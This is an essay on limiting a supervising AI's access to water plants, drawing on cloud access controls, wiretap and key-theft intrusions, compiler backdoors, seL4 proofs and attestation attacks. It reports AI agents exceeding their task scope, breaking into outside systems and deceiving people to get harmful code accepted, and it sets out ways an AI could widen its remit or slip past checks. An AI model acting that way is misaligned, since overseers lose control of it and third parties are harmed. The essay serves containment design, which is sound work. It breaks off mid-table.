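Designers usually try to limit an exception with a short list of triggers. Cloud companies have written such exceptions into services that otherwise wait for a customer's approval. The length of the list matters because each trigger can go off by mistake. If the regional AI watches 40 plants, and each of ten triggers goes off by mistake once in ten years at each plant, the AI would make 40 uninvited visits a year without an emergency. Every new trigger would add four more. People would soon stop regarding such visits as exceptional.

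Rost describes three ways in which the remit of a far more capable AI could grow even if the AI tried to keep to its mandate:

1. Voluntary expansion. Lower-level bodies see how well the AI performs and hand over more work by proper procedures. A town that gave up one of its twenty standard repairs each year would make twenty sensible decisions and end up with none.
2. Crisis. The AI goes beyond its mandate in an emergency, its action succeeds, and the authorities approve it afterwards.
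3. Vague limits. Low chlorine at pump 3 may turn out to depend on the power supply, which depends on the reservoir. An AI that can trace such connections always has a reason to widen its task.

Rost proposes a different defence against each: rules that are hard to change, crisis procedures agreed in advance, and an independent body that decides where the limits lie. All three are needed because the pressures act at the same time. A test that admits the AI only where local bodies can't cope does little, because an AI that outperforms them at almost everything will nearly always pass it. This is a good reason to tie each trigger to a measured danger, such as a chlorine level, and never to a judgement about who would do the job better.

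Rost's historical model is the Roman dictator, whom the Senate could appoint in an emergency for up to six months to preserve the constitution, not change it. In 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost thinks the office worked because the dictator was not much more capable than his peers, who could hold him to their expectations. Modern emergency powers have tended to last and spread, and Rost cites Ferejohn and Pasquino's finding that the means of ending such powers are weaker than the means of granting them.

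Computers can improve on Rome because they can end an emergency power without anyone having to resign. The officer's signature could give the regional AI access for 30 minutes, after which the plant's own clock would close the connection. Each trigger could lapse after a year unless the plants voted to keep it. These measures work well against crises that drag on, but they can't stop the first route, because towns that keep voting to extend the list are using their authority as the rule allows. The most a designer can do is make them vote on each trigger separately and show them how many they have already approved.

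### Training the controller to hold back

A controller with good enough judgement would not need a list of triggers. It would wait for invitations because it understood why it should, and it would recognise the rare cases that justified intervening uninvited. Yudkowsky assumed that something like this was unavoidable, because nobody could rely on force to control a superintelligent AI. He wrote that beyond a certain level of ability, safeguards "must be cooperative", meaning that the AI's own goals have to justify them.

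He nevertheless recommended a backup for younger systems. In his example, an AI makes about 1,000 improvements to itself a day, which its programmers review. If 50,000 are waiting for review, one of the AI's own goals requires it to stop improving itself. At 51,000, another requires it to save its state and shut down. At 51,050, a separate piece of code shuts it down whatever its goals are. Yudkowsky considered this last safeguard makeshift, because an AI that can read its own code might remove it, perhaps mistaking it for a bug.

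The same layering suits invitations. Training can make the regional AI unlikely to try an uninvited command, and the doser can reject the command if the AI tries it anyway. Each rejection also shows the engineers that the training has failed. With training alone, they might not learn of the failure until it affected the water.

*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) argues for training AI agents to leave authority over agreements, commitments and priorities with their human users. An agent could do extensive work within an approved mandate but would refer anything beyond it back to the user, even if other agents or devices asked it to do more. As a reason for caution, Sunehag cites OpenAI's agents breaking into outside systems during security evaluations in July 2026. Investigators found that the agents recognised this was out of scope and sometimes expressed ethical hesitation, which very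 rarely limited what they did.

Two other incidents from 2026 support the same conclusion. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with several AI models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, spread over 10 of those runs. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent deceived people while trying to get harmful code accepted into a public software project. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

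AISI urges caution in reading these numbers. One agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, and some runs had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible by permitted means. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, partly because such instructions had seemed unnecessary for models with alignment training. It is unclear whether the agents knew that they were acting in the real world. Even so, AISI concludes that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

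In the other incident, in June, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the company's statement that its models "took actions we did not intend". OpenAI said it had found no evidence that patient records were involved. The government's own systems had not noticed the intrusion, so it learned of it from OpenAI. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company did not notify his government until 10 September, at least ten weeks later.

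All of these agents were trying to complete tasks, and none was supervising anybody. A supervisor might have less reason to intervene uninvited, because no single result would matter as much to its objective, but it would have far more opportunities. If the regional AI makes ten decisions a day at each of 40 plants, it makes 146,000 a year, and a lapse rate of one in 10,000 would produce about 15 uninvited interventions annually. Testers would need tens of thousands of realistic trials to measure a rate that low, and the AI would have to behave the same way in the trials as it does at work.

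Rost finds no proven way to make a far more capable AI accept correction. The AI might truly value accepting limits, but getting it to do so is the same problem as giving an AI the right goals. Its architecture might instead make escape impossible at any level of ability, but nobody has demonstrated this. Rost also leaves open that a capable AI might reason its way to endorsing its limits, because people's trust makes its work more effective. For now, this uncertainty is a reason to use locks wherever they work. Training matters most where locks don't work, as with the river, the price of electricity and the advice the regional AI gives when a plant asks for it.

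## From 2004: telephone and cloud operators that must ask before entering

Telephone and cloud companies work under a rule much like the one at the waterworks. They run the machines that carry their customers' calls and hold their files, but they may look inside only with a warrant or the customer's approval. Their experience shows how an entrance meant to open only on request fares over years of use and attempts by real intruders. It can't show how well the rule would hold against a far more capable controller, because the companies' staff have ordinary human abilities.

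### Wiretaps without warrants

In most countries, the police take a warrant to the phone company, which then taps the line. Prevelakis and Spinellis, in *The Athens Affair*, explain how Ericsson's telephone switches divided this job between two programs. One ran inside the switch and copied calls to a line where the police could listen. The phone company's staff used the other to enter each warrant. Both programs kept lists, so an auditor who found a tap on the first list with no matching warrant on the second would know that something was wrong.

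Vodafone Greece had not bought the second program, but an upgrade in early 2003 included the first. The company's switches could now tap phones, although its staff had no way to enter a warrant.

Just before the August 2004 Athens Olympics, intruders installed their own software in three of the switches. They patched 29 of the roughly 1,760 blocks of code in a switch so they could start the copying function directly, and sent the copied calls to mobile phones they controlled. They tapped about 100 phones, including those of the prime minister and his ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice. Their software stored the tapped numbers in its own part of the memory and left itself out of the list of running programs. If they typed six spaces after an ordinary command, the switch stopped logging their actions and silenced the alarm that should have reported that logging had stopped.

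In January 2005 the intruders updated their software and accidentally stopped some text messages from arriving. Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate, and Ericsson found the tapped numbers in a routine copy of a switch's memory. The taps had run for more than five months, but the switches kept their transaction logs for only five days, to leave space for billing data. Vodafone later wiped the access logs of two servers during an upgrade and threw away the visitors' books on schedule. It also removed the rogue software before the police could trace the phones receiving the intercepted calls. A regulator fined the company €76 million. When Prevelakis and Spinellis published their account in 2007, nobody had identified the intruders.

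Buying the warrant program might not have protected Vodafone. The copying function worked for anyone who controlled the switch, and the intruders kept their taps off the official list that an auditor would have compared with the warrants. The function itself should have required a warrant, as the doser at pump 3 requires a receipt. Leaving the function out of switches that didn't need it would have been better still. If a routine update adds a remote repair function to pump 3, the plant has a new entrance even if the local agent never issues an invitation. The engineers should disable that function until they need it. Spinellis reports that Blaze, who defeated the Clipper chip's escrow, saw the Greek case as evidence that interception functions built into a network become attractive targets for abuse.

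Prevelakis and Spinellis think the two companies had the information to find the taps much earlier. Calls on the tapped phones coincided with calls to the intruders' phones, so a statistical comparison of the call records might have revealed the pattern. This check doesn't rely on the switch's own list of taps, but it does require records that the rogue software couldn't alter, perhaps from a separate monitoring computer.

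In 2024 a group known as Salt Typhoon, which the US government links to China, broke into American phone companies, at least nine by the White House's count that December. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said in a joint statement that the intruders had stolen customers' call records and obtained the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They said the intruders had also copied information covered by court-ordered requests from law enforcement. A 1994 law requires phone companies to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In the statement, the agencies did not say whether the intruders had used the wiretap functions to listen in.

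The intruders in the United States took, among other things, records of lawful requests, which the intruders in Greece had avoided. A spy agency can use such records to learn which of its agents the police are tapping and withdraw them. Even if the waterworks published only commitments to its invitations, a saboteur who got into the computer that holds the originals could read them, so that computer needs as much protection as the pumps.

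CISA responded by advising senior officials and politicians to use end-to-end encryption, in which only the people talking hold the keys. Someone who breaks into the phone company then can't listen to their conversations. But Prevelakis and Spinellis point out that such encryption also makes legal wiretaps very difficult for the police.

### Customer Lockbox

Cloud companies face the same problem when their engineers repair a customer's service. Since most faults don't require anyone to see the customer's files, the companies can treat access to them as a special case. Microsoft sells a feature called Customer Lockbox, which gives the customer the last word. In Microsoft 365, its office and email service, a repair goes as follows:

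1. A user has a problem with a mailbox and opens a support ticket.
2. A Microsoft engineer studies the ticket and decides that the repair requires access to the customer's content.
3. The engineer files a request that identifies the customer, the ticket and the service, and estimates how long the work will take.
4. A Microsoft manager approves or refuses the request.
5. If the manager approves, the customer's designated approver gets an email. The email contains no sign-in link, so approvers can distrust any message that does.
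6. The approver signs in separately and accepts or rejects the request. If nobody approves it within 12 hours, it lapses.
7. The engineer does the repair using commands that Microsoft has approved beforehand. Access ends automatically after the requested time, which can't exceed four hours.
8. The audit log records the approver's decision and each of the engineer's actions, under the name "Microsoft Operator".

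In Azure, which rents out computing power and storage, the internal check in step 4 is partly automatic. According to Microsoft, a program considers how much the engineer wants to reach, what permissions the work needs and how securely the engineer has logged in, and it may also call for a manager's approval. The terms of access differ from product to product:

| | Request lapses after | Access lasts |
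|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | 12 hours | As long as requested, up to 4 hours |
| Azure | 4 days | As long as requested |
| Power Platform | 4 days | 8 hours |

Power Platform is Microsoft's set of tools for building business applications. Microsoft's *Securely access customer data by using Customer Lockbox in Power Platform* states that nobody can change the eight-hour access period and that a customer can't withdraw an approval during it. If a local agent with this contract saw the regional AI damaging pump 3 after ten minutes, it couldn't end the AI's access for another seven hours and fifty minutes. Even if the contract allowed withdrawal, withdrawing approval wouldn't undo the changes the AI had already made.

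In all three products, silence counts as refusal, which is the right default for an invitation rule. But the engineer drafts the terms, and the customer can only accept or reject them. In Azure and Power Platform, Microsoft can also start the process itself after detecting a problem the customer hasn't reported. This makes Lockbox more a rule about permission than about invitation. Refusing also carries a risk, since Microsoft warns Power Platform customers that a slow answer could prolong an outage.

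Customers have to turn the feature on, and in Microsoft 365 it comes only with certain subscriptions or as a paid add-on. A customer without it relies on Microsoft's internal rule that a second employee must approve each request.

### Google's three controls

Google Cloud's Access Transparency logs what Google's staff do with a customer's data. Access Approval makes them ask the customer first, and Key Access Justifications lets the customer refuse the use of an encryption key based on the reason Google gives.

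A request under Access Approval specifies the data, the reason, the country where the employee is based, and the country where the employee is physically present. Google Cloud's *Approving Access Approval requests* explains that the customer chooses when access ends, and that a request lapses after 14 days at most. Access also ends when the reason for it no longer applies, for instance when the support ticket closes. Unlike Power Platform's customers, Google's can revoke an approval at any time.

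Any Google employee who fits the stated reason and locations can use the approval, and approval for a folder covers everything in it. Because the approval doesn't name a person, it resembles an invitation to "a regional AI", which any copy of the AI could accept. That may be acceptable if the copies are interchangeable, but it makes it harder to find out later which copy did the damage.

Google signs each approval cryptographically so that nobody can alter it later. By default, Google manages the signing key itself, although it is also the party requesting access. Customers can instead supply their own key and can keep it with an outside company. Google Cloud's *(Optional) Configure Access Approval with a custom signing key* states that the customer must then allow a Google service account to sign with it. Because Google's software still requests each signature, keeping the key elsewhere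 helps only if something there can refuse to sign.

### When the operator does not have to ask

Both companies publish exceptions, and these show what an invitation rule looks like after a commercial operator has adapted it to its own needs.

1. Emergencies. For Azure, Microsoft's engineers can skip the request when they must act urgently to restore a service, prevent the loss or corruption of data, or investigate a security or abuse incident. For Power Platform, the exception covers emergencies outside standard procedures, such as a major outage. Google Cloud's *Overview of administrative access controls* defines an emergency as an urgent threat to the integrity of Google's services or infrastructure, or to a customer's services or content. Google may then override the customer's approval policy.
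2. Incidental exposure. An engineer may see customer data while working on something else. Microsoft's example is a network team that records traffic to find a fault and captures some of a customer's data with it.
3. Legal demands. A court order or similar demand doesn't trigger a Lockbox request in any of the three Microsoft products. Microsoft says it tries to send the authorities to the customer instead. Google gives itself automatic approval for legal requests, and its log omits any access that the law forbids it to disclose.
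4. Automated systems. According to Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions*, the log leaves out access by Google's standard programs, if several people have reviewed their code for security and privacy. The exclusions from the log also apply to Access Approval.
5. Data outside the definition. Google doesn't log queries that aren't aimed at customer data, such as one for the average size of records across many customers, or the viewing of resource names. It also leaves out access that the customer has granted through ordinary user permissions, which a different log records.
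6. Excluded features. Power Platform's Lockbox doesn't cover Microsoft's manual review of data that customers share for its Copilot AI features. It also leaves out functions that run on the Azure OpenAI service, unless their documentation says otherwise.

The operator writes this list and can lengthen it. In July 2024, Microsoft described Azure emergencies as cases needing urgent action to restore services or protect data. By June 2025 it had added investigating "a security or abuse incident". This is a much broader reason to enter, because an investigator may need to look at almost anything. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent guide to the company's products, still used the narrower description in April 2026, so a customer who reads only a summary may miss such a change.

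The operator also decides when an emergency exists. There is a good moral case for some exceptions, but neither company requires an outsider, like the town's public health officer, to declare the emergency. Google at least leaves a record. Google Cloud's *Anatomy of an Access Approval request* explains that access during an outage investigation or for a legal request used to produce no approval request, but now appears in the customer's history as "auto-approved". Customers can now count these entries and complain if they become common.

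The exception for automated systems would matter most if the operator were an AI. Google's rules protect customers' data from being seen by people, so they exempt a program if no person can view or export the data it handles. A regional AI that read a plant's records and changed its settings might qualify, provided its code had passed review. It could then work in every plant without producing a request or a log entry. An invitation rule for a supervising AI therefore has to cover automated access first.

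### A key the operator does not hold

Access Approval alone is a check that Google's software performs on Google's computers. Somebody who controls those computers could change the check, so the customer depends on Google's good conduct, backed by contracts and auditors. Encryption can turn this promise into an obstacle if the key is elsewhere. The service encrypts the records with a working key k, and an outside key manager encrypts k with a master key K that never leaves it:

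```
stored records = E(k, records)
stored key     = E(K, k)
```

To read the records, Google must send the stored key to the key manager and ask for k. Key Access Justifications requires Google to include a reason, which the key manager checks against the customer's policy before returning k or refusing. Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications* states that, for some packages aimed at customers with strict national requirements, the external key manager alone enforces this policy. If the key manager refuses, neither an order from Google's management nor a break-in at Google can make the stored records readable. Google Cloud therefore claims that it can't decrypt stored data without the customer's approval.

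The same arrangement can close the gap left by automatic approvals. Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval* recommends it to customers who want Google staff to have access only when an approval is signed with the customer's own key. The key manager can then refuse to sign if the customer's policy doesn't allow the stated reason for access, even when that reason is an outage.

But the obstacle protects only data in storage. Once the key manager has released k so that a service can work with the records, they are readable in the memory of a computer that Google controls. (Some companies now build servers that their own staff can't log in to, which addresses part of this problem.)

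The reasons also come from Google, and the key manager can't verify them. Google Cloud's *Justification reason codes* lists more than a dozen outcomes, from a customer using their own data to a legal demand. Google Cloud's *View and act on justifications* warns that the service becomes unavailable if the customer refuses either their own access or routine system operations, so a dishonest operator would give one of those two reasons. Google also recommends allowing a catch-all reason, to reduce the risk of an outage. Google uses this reason when a technical fault prevents it from being more precise, and it can cover access by support staff. Part of the guarantee therefore still depends on Google keeping its promise to protect the integrity of the reasons.

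For seven days after Google makes an emergency entry, ordinary requests involving the same project carry a different reason code. So do requests made within seven days after a Google administrator resets the customer's most powerful account. The customer can set the key manager to refuse requests with these codes, though this would interrupt the service. The waterworks could usefully copy this by marking every invitation in the week after an emergency visit and requiring an extra approver for it, in case the regional AI had used the visit to make the local agent more willing to ask for help.

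Keeping the key outside the operator's control prevents the operator from reading the encrypted records, but not from deleting them or switching off the service. The outside key manager can also fail. If it is unavailable 0.1% of the time, the customer may be unable to open stored data for almost nine hours a year.

The receipt check in pump 3's doser is stronger than Google's because it can compare the dose in the command with the invitation, while the key manager can check only the stated reason for opening the data.

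### A stolen key that opened every mailbox

In May and June 2023, intruders read the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people without sending anyone an access request. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and private experts, identifies them as Storm-0558, a group it links to China. The group read the email of the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

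The intruders had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, which let them make their own login tokens. The mail system treated them as the owners of the accounts. An approval procedure for Microsoft's engineers gave no protection because no engineer was requesting access.

The key belonged to Microsoft's system for private customers and should not have opened the mailboxes of governments or companies. A mail server needs to make two checks:

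```
accept the token only if
    its signature is valid, and
    the signing key may issue tokens for this mailbox
```

At its customers' request, Microsoft had begun to list the keys of both systems in one place, but it had not properly updated the software meant to tell them apart. The mail server therefore accepted a genuine signature from the wrong key, and anyone who held that key could open essentially any mailbox in Microsoft's online email service.

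The key was also still in use after March 2021, when Microsoft had planned to retire it. Microsoft replaced the keys for its business system automatically but replaced those for private customers by hand, and it stopped the manual replacements in 2021 after one contributed to a major outage. It had no alarm to warn staff that an old key was still in use. Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the intruders had obtained the key, including a malicious insider and a quantum computer, but still did not know the answer when the Board reported.

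These failures support letting each local agent issue its own invitations. If the regional AI's company ran one login service for 40 plants, a thief who stole its signing key could forge invitations to all of them. If each plant had its own key, the thief would have to steal 40. Each plant's checking program should accept only that plant's keys, and should reject any key after a fixed date even if nobody has replaced it. Microsoft's forgotten key went on working, but a key that expired would block repairs, which the engineers would notice.

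### Who could read the log

The State Department, rather than Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, because it had paid for a more expensive licence that included MailItemsAccessed, a log of mailbox access. Its security team had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised an alert when a program used a mailbox in an unusual way. The alerts on 16 June could have been another false alarm, but the team investigated and told Microsoft the same day.

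Most other victims had no such log. Microsoft could turn it on once it knew about the intrusion, but could not supply earlier data because it had not collected them. It first told the Commerce Department that the intruders had taken data on 21 June, but later records showed that they had been in since at least 6 June. Britain's cybersecurity agency could not verify Microsoft's account of earlier activity there. The agency also spent two days collecting victims' devices because Microsoft's initial advice suggested that the intruders were stealing tokens from them.

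CISA reproduced the intruders' method of reading the mail, though not the forged token, and concluded that they could not have avoided leaving entries wherever that log was running. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies give every customer a minimum level of logging by default, at no extra charge. Microsoft had already announced in July 2023 that it would include more detailed email logs in its standard service.

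Records of approvals can have the same weakness. In Power Platform, the audit log omits a customer's decision to approve or refuse access if the person who made it doesn't have the right licence. At the waterworks, the record of visits should not depend on what the plant pays the regional AI's company. The plant's own recorder should run from the first day and keep entries for far longer than an intrusion is likely to stay hidden. Five days was much too short in Athens, and even Microsoft's standard 30 days left it unclear whether the intrusion there had begun before 15 May.

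Outsiders had little means of correcting a false statement Microsoft made about its own failure. In September 2023 the company published an account saying that the intruders had probably found the stolen key in a file left by a crashed program. It soon realised that it had no evidence that such a file contained the key, and admitted this to the Board in November. It corrected the public statement only in March 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly.

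Someone must also be able to interpret the log. The Board heard that few organisations analysed MailItemsAccessed in detail and that smaller ones would struggle to do so, while the State Department drew on three years of experience with suspicious mailbox access. A waterworks can't maintain a team with that experience for a few visits a month, but 40 plants could share the cost of one analyst, as long as the regional AI's company neither employs the analyst nor supplies the software that sorts the alerts.

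## From 2009: who controls the software and hardware that enforce the rule

The doser at pump 3 obeys a command only if it comes with a receipt, which a small computer checks against public keys in its memory. If the regional AI's company maintains that computer, it doesn't need to forge a signature. It could install an update that skips the check, or replace the quorum's public key with its own and sign as many invitations as it likes. The log might then contain only valid invitations.

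Anyone who can install a new kernel can change every rule the kernel enforces. Most devices accept only updates signed with a particular key, so the holder of that key decides which kernel they run. Someone who can open the case may be able to read the memory or replace the chip that checks signatures. Yudkowsky's Sysop would have had all these powers by design, as everybody's operating system, while the regional AI could get them through an ordinary maintenance contract.

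### Why reading the source code is not enough

The company could publish the source code of the checking program and let anyone inspect it. But computers don't run the text that programmers write, only the machine instructions that a compiler makes from it. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described how he had used this gap to plant a bug:

1. He changed a compiler so that it recognised the Unix login program and translated it wrongly. The resulting program accepted each user's password, but also one that Thompson knew.
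2. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this. He therefore added a second change, which made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes whenever it translated it.
3. He compiled the altered source once, installed the result as the official compiler, and restored the original source.

After that, the source of both programs was clean, but every compiler built from it still contained the bug. A compiler could use the same method to make the waterworks' checking program accept a second public key. Inspectors could read every line of source code for the program and the compiler without finding that key. Thompson added that the bug could also be in a loader or a processor's microcode, and that it becomes harder to detect at each lower level.

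Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a test for such bugs from an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. Let A be the suspect compiler and T an unrelated one. In the simplest case, A's makers say that they produced it by having it compile its own source. The test is then:

```
stage 1 = compile(source of A, using T)
stage 2 = compile(source of A, using stage 1)
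Is stage 2 identical to A, bit for bit?
```

Stage 1 will look different from A, because T translates differently. But stage 1 and an uncorrupted A are translations of the same source, so they should behave alike. If each compiles that source, the outputs should be identical. If A contains Thompson's bug, stage 2 will lack it and the outputs will not match. Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including GCC, a large compiler in industrial use, and one that had been deliberately corrupted.

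The assumptions are demanding. The computer that runs the test, the tool that compares the results, and T itself must contain nothing that would affect the outcome. T must also interpret A's source as its programmers intended, and that source must describe a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. A match shows only that A corresponds to its source, so somebody still has to check that the source is harmless.

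T can be slow, and Wheeler suggests it could even be a secret compiler that no attacker has seen. For the waterworks, the difficulty is finding a compiler that the controller hasn't influenced. If AI systems come to write and maintain all the common compilers, an old or very simple one written by people would be worth keeping for this test alone.

### What the seL4 proofs cover

Even an honest compiler faithfully translates the programmers' mistakes, and a controller may need only one mistake in the kernel. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, reported a proof that the C code of a complete general-purpose kernel matches its specification. The specification describes what the kernel should do in response to every request. They proved that, for every starting state s and sequence of events a,

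```
results(C code, s, a) ⊆ results(specification, s, a)
```

The code can therefore do only what the specification allows. The proof covers requests from faulty or malicious programs, so no request can crash the kernel as long as the proof's assumptions hold. A program called Isabelle/HOL checked every step.

The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof had about 200,000 lines. The proof took around 20 person-years, 11 of them on seL4 itself and the rest on research and tools. Designing and writing the kernel had taken 2.2 person-years. Earlier use of the kernel had uncovered 16 defects in the C code, and the proof uncovered another 144. Many were simple slips, such as typing errors, but some could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure.

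Sewell and colleagues added the integrity theorem in 2011, at a cost of about 10 person-months. In plain words:

*Whatever a program does, the kernel lets it change only what the access policy allows it to change.*

This is nearly the invitation rule. A companion theorem shows that a program can't use the kernel to gain authority beyond what the policy grants. If the policy gives the regional AI's repair program access only to the doser at pump 3, the program can't alter the controls of pump 2, and the engineers can know this without understanding its code.

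The team had tried twice to show that seL4 follows the take-grant model. Both attempts were difficult because one request to the kernel corresponds to several take-grant steps, and the conditions for each step may not hold partway through the request. Comparing the kernel with a fixed policy was much easier.

The theorem doesn't cover a program that has complete control over another component or can pass capabilities to it. An issuing program needs powers of this kind. Sewell and colleagues give the example of a device that connects a terminal to either of two networks, which must not exchange information. A large, untrusted Linux system carries the data. At each switch, a small manager destroys that system and starts a fresh copy connected to the other network. The manager has access to everything, so the designers must verify its behaviour separately. The waterworks would also have to verify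 its issuing program separately, which is another reason to keep that program small.

The integrity theorem covers only changes to data, so it would not stop the regional AI from reading the billing records. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in another paper called *seL4*, addressed this by proving a version of intransitive noninterference. The work took 51 person-months and revealed, among other things, that the kernel destroys an object when the last capability to it disappears, so one program could signal to another by deleting a capability. They closed this channel by requiring a spare copy of the capability that nobody can delete. Connections between separated programs therefore have to be permanent, but an invitation opens a connection and later closes it, so the plant would probably need a separate proof for each changeover.

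Both theorems depend on assumptions that a controller could try to undermine:

- Hardware. The processor must work as the model describes, and nobody may have tampered with it. Many network cards and other devices can write directly to memory, and so could overwrite the kernel. Designers have to leave out such devices or verify the software that controls them.
- Boot. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 1,200 lines of start-up code that the proofs leave out, and about 340 lines of low-level code for Arm processors that they assume to be correct.
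- Configuration. The first program to run has complete authority. It must give each component the right capabilities, and in Murray and colleagues' design it then destroys itself. If the regional AI's company supplies this program, it decides who gets access to what. Some versions of seL4 come with a verified program for this job.
- Timing. The integrity theorem needs no assumption about timing leaks. The theorem about reading doesn't cover them. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, reports that work to prove that seL4 can prevent them is still under way.

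The 2009 proof also assumed that the compiler was correct. Heiser (2026) points out that GCC has hundreds of thousands of lines of code, likely contains bugs, and may not interpret C as the proofs do. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a further proof that the kernel's machine instructions implement its C code. Thompson's trick would fail for configurations with this proof, because an automatic tool checks the compiler's output.

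According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009, although small defects have turned up in every kind of code the proofs leave out. This is the project's own count, but *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* gives an example of a defect outside the proofs. A fault on 32-bit Arm processors could crash even verified configurations, because the proofs assume that the cache-management instructions are correct. The Foundation's *Verified Configurations* adds that none of the verified versions accounts for debugging interfaces. An engineer who leaves one switched on at pump 3 can therefore no longer rely on the proofs.

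Klein and colleagues also accept the objection that a program can match a specification that is itself wrong, but note that the specification is a third of the length of the C code and easier to analyse. Sison finds that nobody has yet proved that the specification does everything the seL4 manual leads programmers to expect. The waterworks would face the same question about its own rules, since even a perfect kernel will enforce a bad policy.

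### How a machine can show what it is running

A proof about seL4 is no help if the computer is running something else. Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about which software it is running. If the checking program ran on a distant server, the local agent could test it as follows:

1. When the server starts, permanent code in its chip runs first. It computes the hash of the next program, the loader, and adds it to a register that software can extend but can't reset without restarting the machine.
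2. The loader does the same for the kernel, and the kernel does the same for the checking program. Each step replaces the register's value R with H(R, hash of the next program).
3. The local agent sends the server a random number.
4. The hardware signs R, the random number and a public key for the connection. It uses a secret key that is unique to the chip and that the manufacturer has certified.
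5. The local agent checks the signature and compares R with a published value, which anyone can recompute by building the software from its source. If they match, the agent uses the public key to open an encrypted connection.

A malicious kernel can't hide by changing R, because the loader has already recorded the kernel's hash. The random number stops the server from reusing an old statement, and the public key ties the statement to this connection.

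The comparison identifies the software that the machine loaded, so R stays the same if the regional AI later exploits a bug to take over the running program. The local agent also has to trust the manufacturer, which could certify a key for a chip that reports false measurements.

### Servers that their operators can't log in to

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, began using a design called Nitro in 2017. It moves storage, networking and management to separate cards and leaves a small program to divide the main processor between customers. AWS states that no person or system can log in to these servers or read customers' memory. Staff can use only a fixed set of management commands, which AWS logs. In 2023 the security company NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gap that would undermine these claims.

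A thief with an administrator's password, or a technician under pressure, therefore has no login to use. But the design restricts Amazon's employees much more than it restricts the company, which writes, signs and installs the software and could add a login in a later version.

Apple tried to restrict itself as well. In June 2024 it announced Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too large for a phone, and set five requirements for it:

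- The server uses personal data only to answer the request, and keeps none of it afterwards.
- Technical means enforce the guarantees, without relying on outside components.
- Staff have no special access that could bypass the protections, even during an outage.
- An attacker can't target one user without attacking the whole system.
- Independent researchers can verify that the servers run the software Apple has published.

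The last requirement relies on attestation and a public transparency log, in which Apple records the measurement of every production release. The phone encrypts its request so that only servers whose attested software is in the log can read it. Apple therefore can't secretly install special software on one server and still receive requests there. Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of the log entry, so a release may be in use before outsiders have examined it.

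The third requirement is stricter than the cloud companies' rules for human access, which make exceptions for outages. It shows that a large operator can at least design a service without emergency access for its staff. But Apple also designs the chips, signs the software and writes the phone program that does the checking. The log would expose a harmful release but wouldn't prevent it. A waterworks should accept only versions that its own quorum has approved, and publication alone should not count as approval.

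### Boards that cost less than a repair visit

Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell hardware for confidential computing, which is supposed to protect a program even from the owner of the machine it runs on. Intel's and AMD's processors encrypt the program's memory and can attest to its software. In autumn 2025, three research teams defeated this protection with small circuit boards that sit between a server's memory and its processor:

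| Attack | Type of memory | Cost of equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under $50 | Access to memory protected by Intel, and false attestations on AMD |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, the newer type | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys from up-to-date Intel machines, secrets from AMD machines, and false attestations for Nvidia's hardware |

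The attacks exploit the way these servers encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so an observer can recognise repetitions. WireTap and TEE.fail used such patterns to work out the one-time number behind a signature. In a Schnorr signature, where z = r + c·s, anybody who learns r can calculate the secret key:

```
s = (z − r) / c
```

Intel's attestation signatures use a different formula with the same weakness. Someone who has extracted the key can run any software on any computer and sign a statement that it is the approved version. Battering RAM instead uses a board that behaves normally while the machine starts and passes the checks, then redirects some memory addresses.

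The attacker has to open the server to fit the board, and must also control its ordinary software. Intel and AMD replied that the products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. Software can hide some of the patterns, for instance by mixing random numbers into secrets, but it can't change the encryption method, which is built into the chip. Intel's early design for personal computers gave better protection by using a fresh counter for each write and a tree of hashes over the data, much like a transparency log. It covered at most a few hundred megabytes, and Intel dropped it on servers to protect far more memory.

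Physical access is a much greater concern for the waterworks than for an ordinary cloud customer. The customer mainly fears a dishonest technician, and the cloud company has guards and cameras, as well as a reputation to protect. If the checking program runs in the regional AI's data centre, the lock has to keep out the building's owner. The AI's company can open the server whenever and for as long as it likes, and pass the work off as maintenance. It could also practise on identical machines first. If the plants accept a statement from any genuine chip, one extracted key is enough to deceive all 40.

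Each plant could accept only the chips on its own list, but the company would have those chips too. Apple photographs the components of its servers in detail before sealing them, and has an outside observer monitor a further check in the data centre. The plants could insist on similar inspections, though an observer would have to be present whenever anyone opened the case. It seems safer to keep the final check out of the controller's buildings.

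### Dividing the ownership

A waterworks can arrange for different parties to control different parts of the trusted computing base, even though no waterworks can design its own chips, write its own kernel and build its own compiler.

| Arrangement | Main cost | What a controller that designs the chips still has |
|---|---|---|
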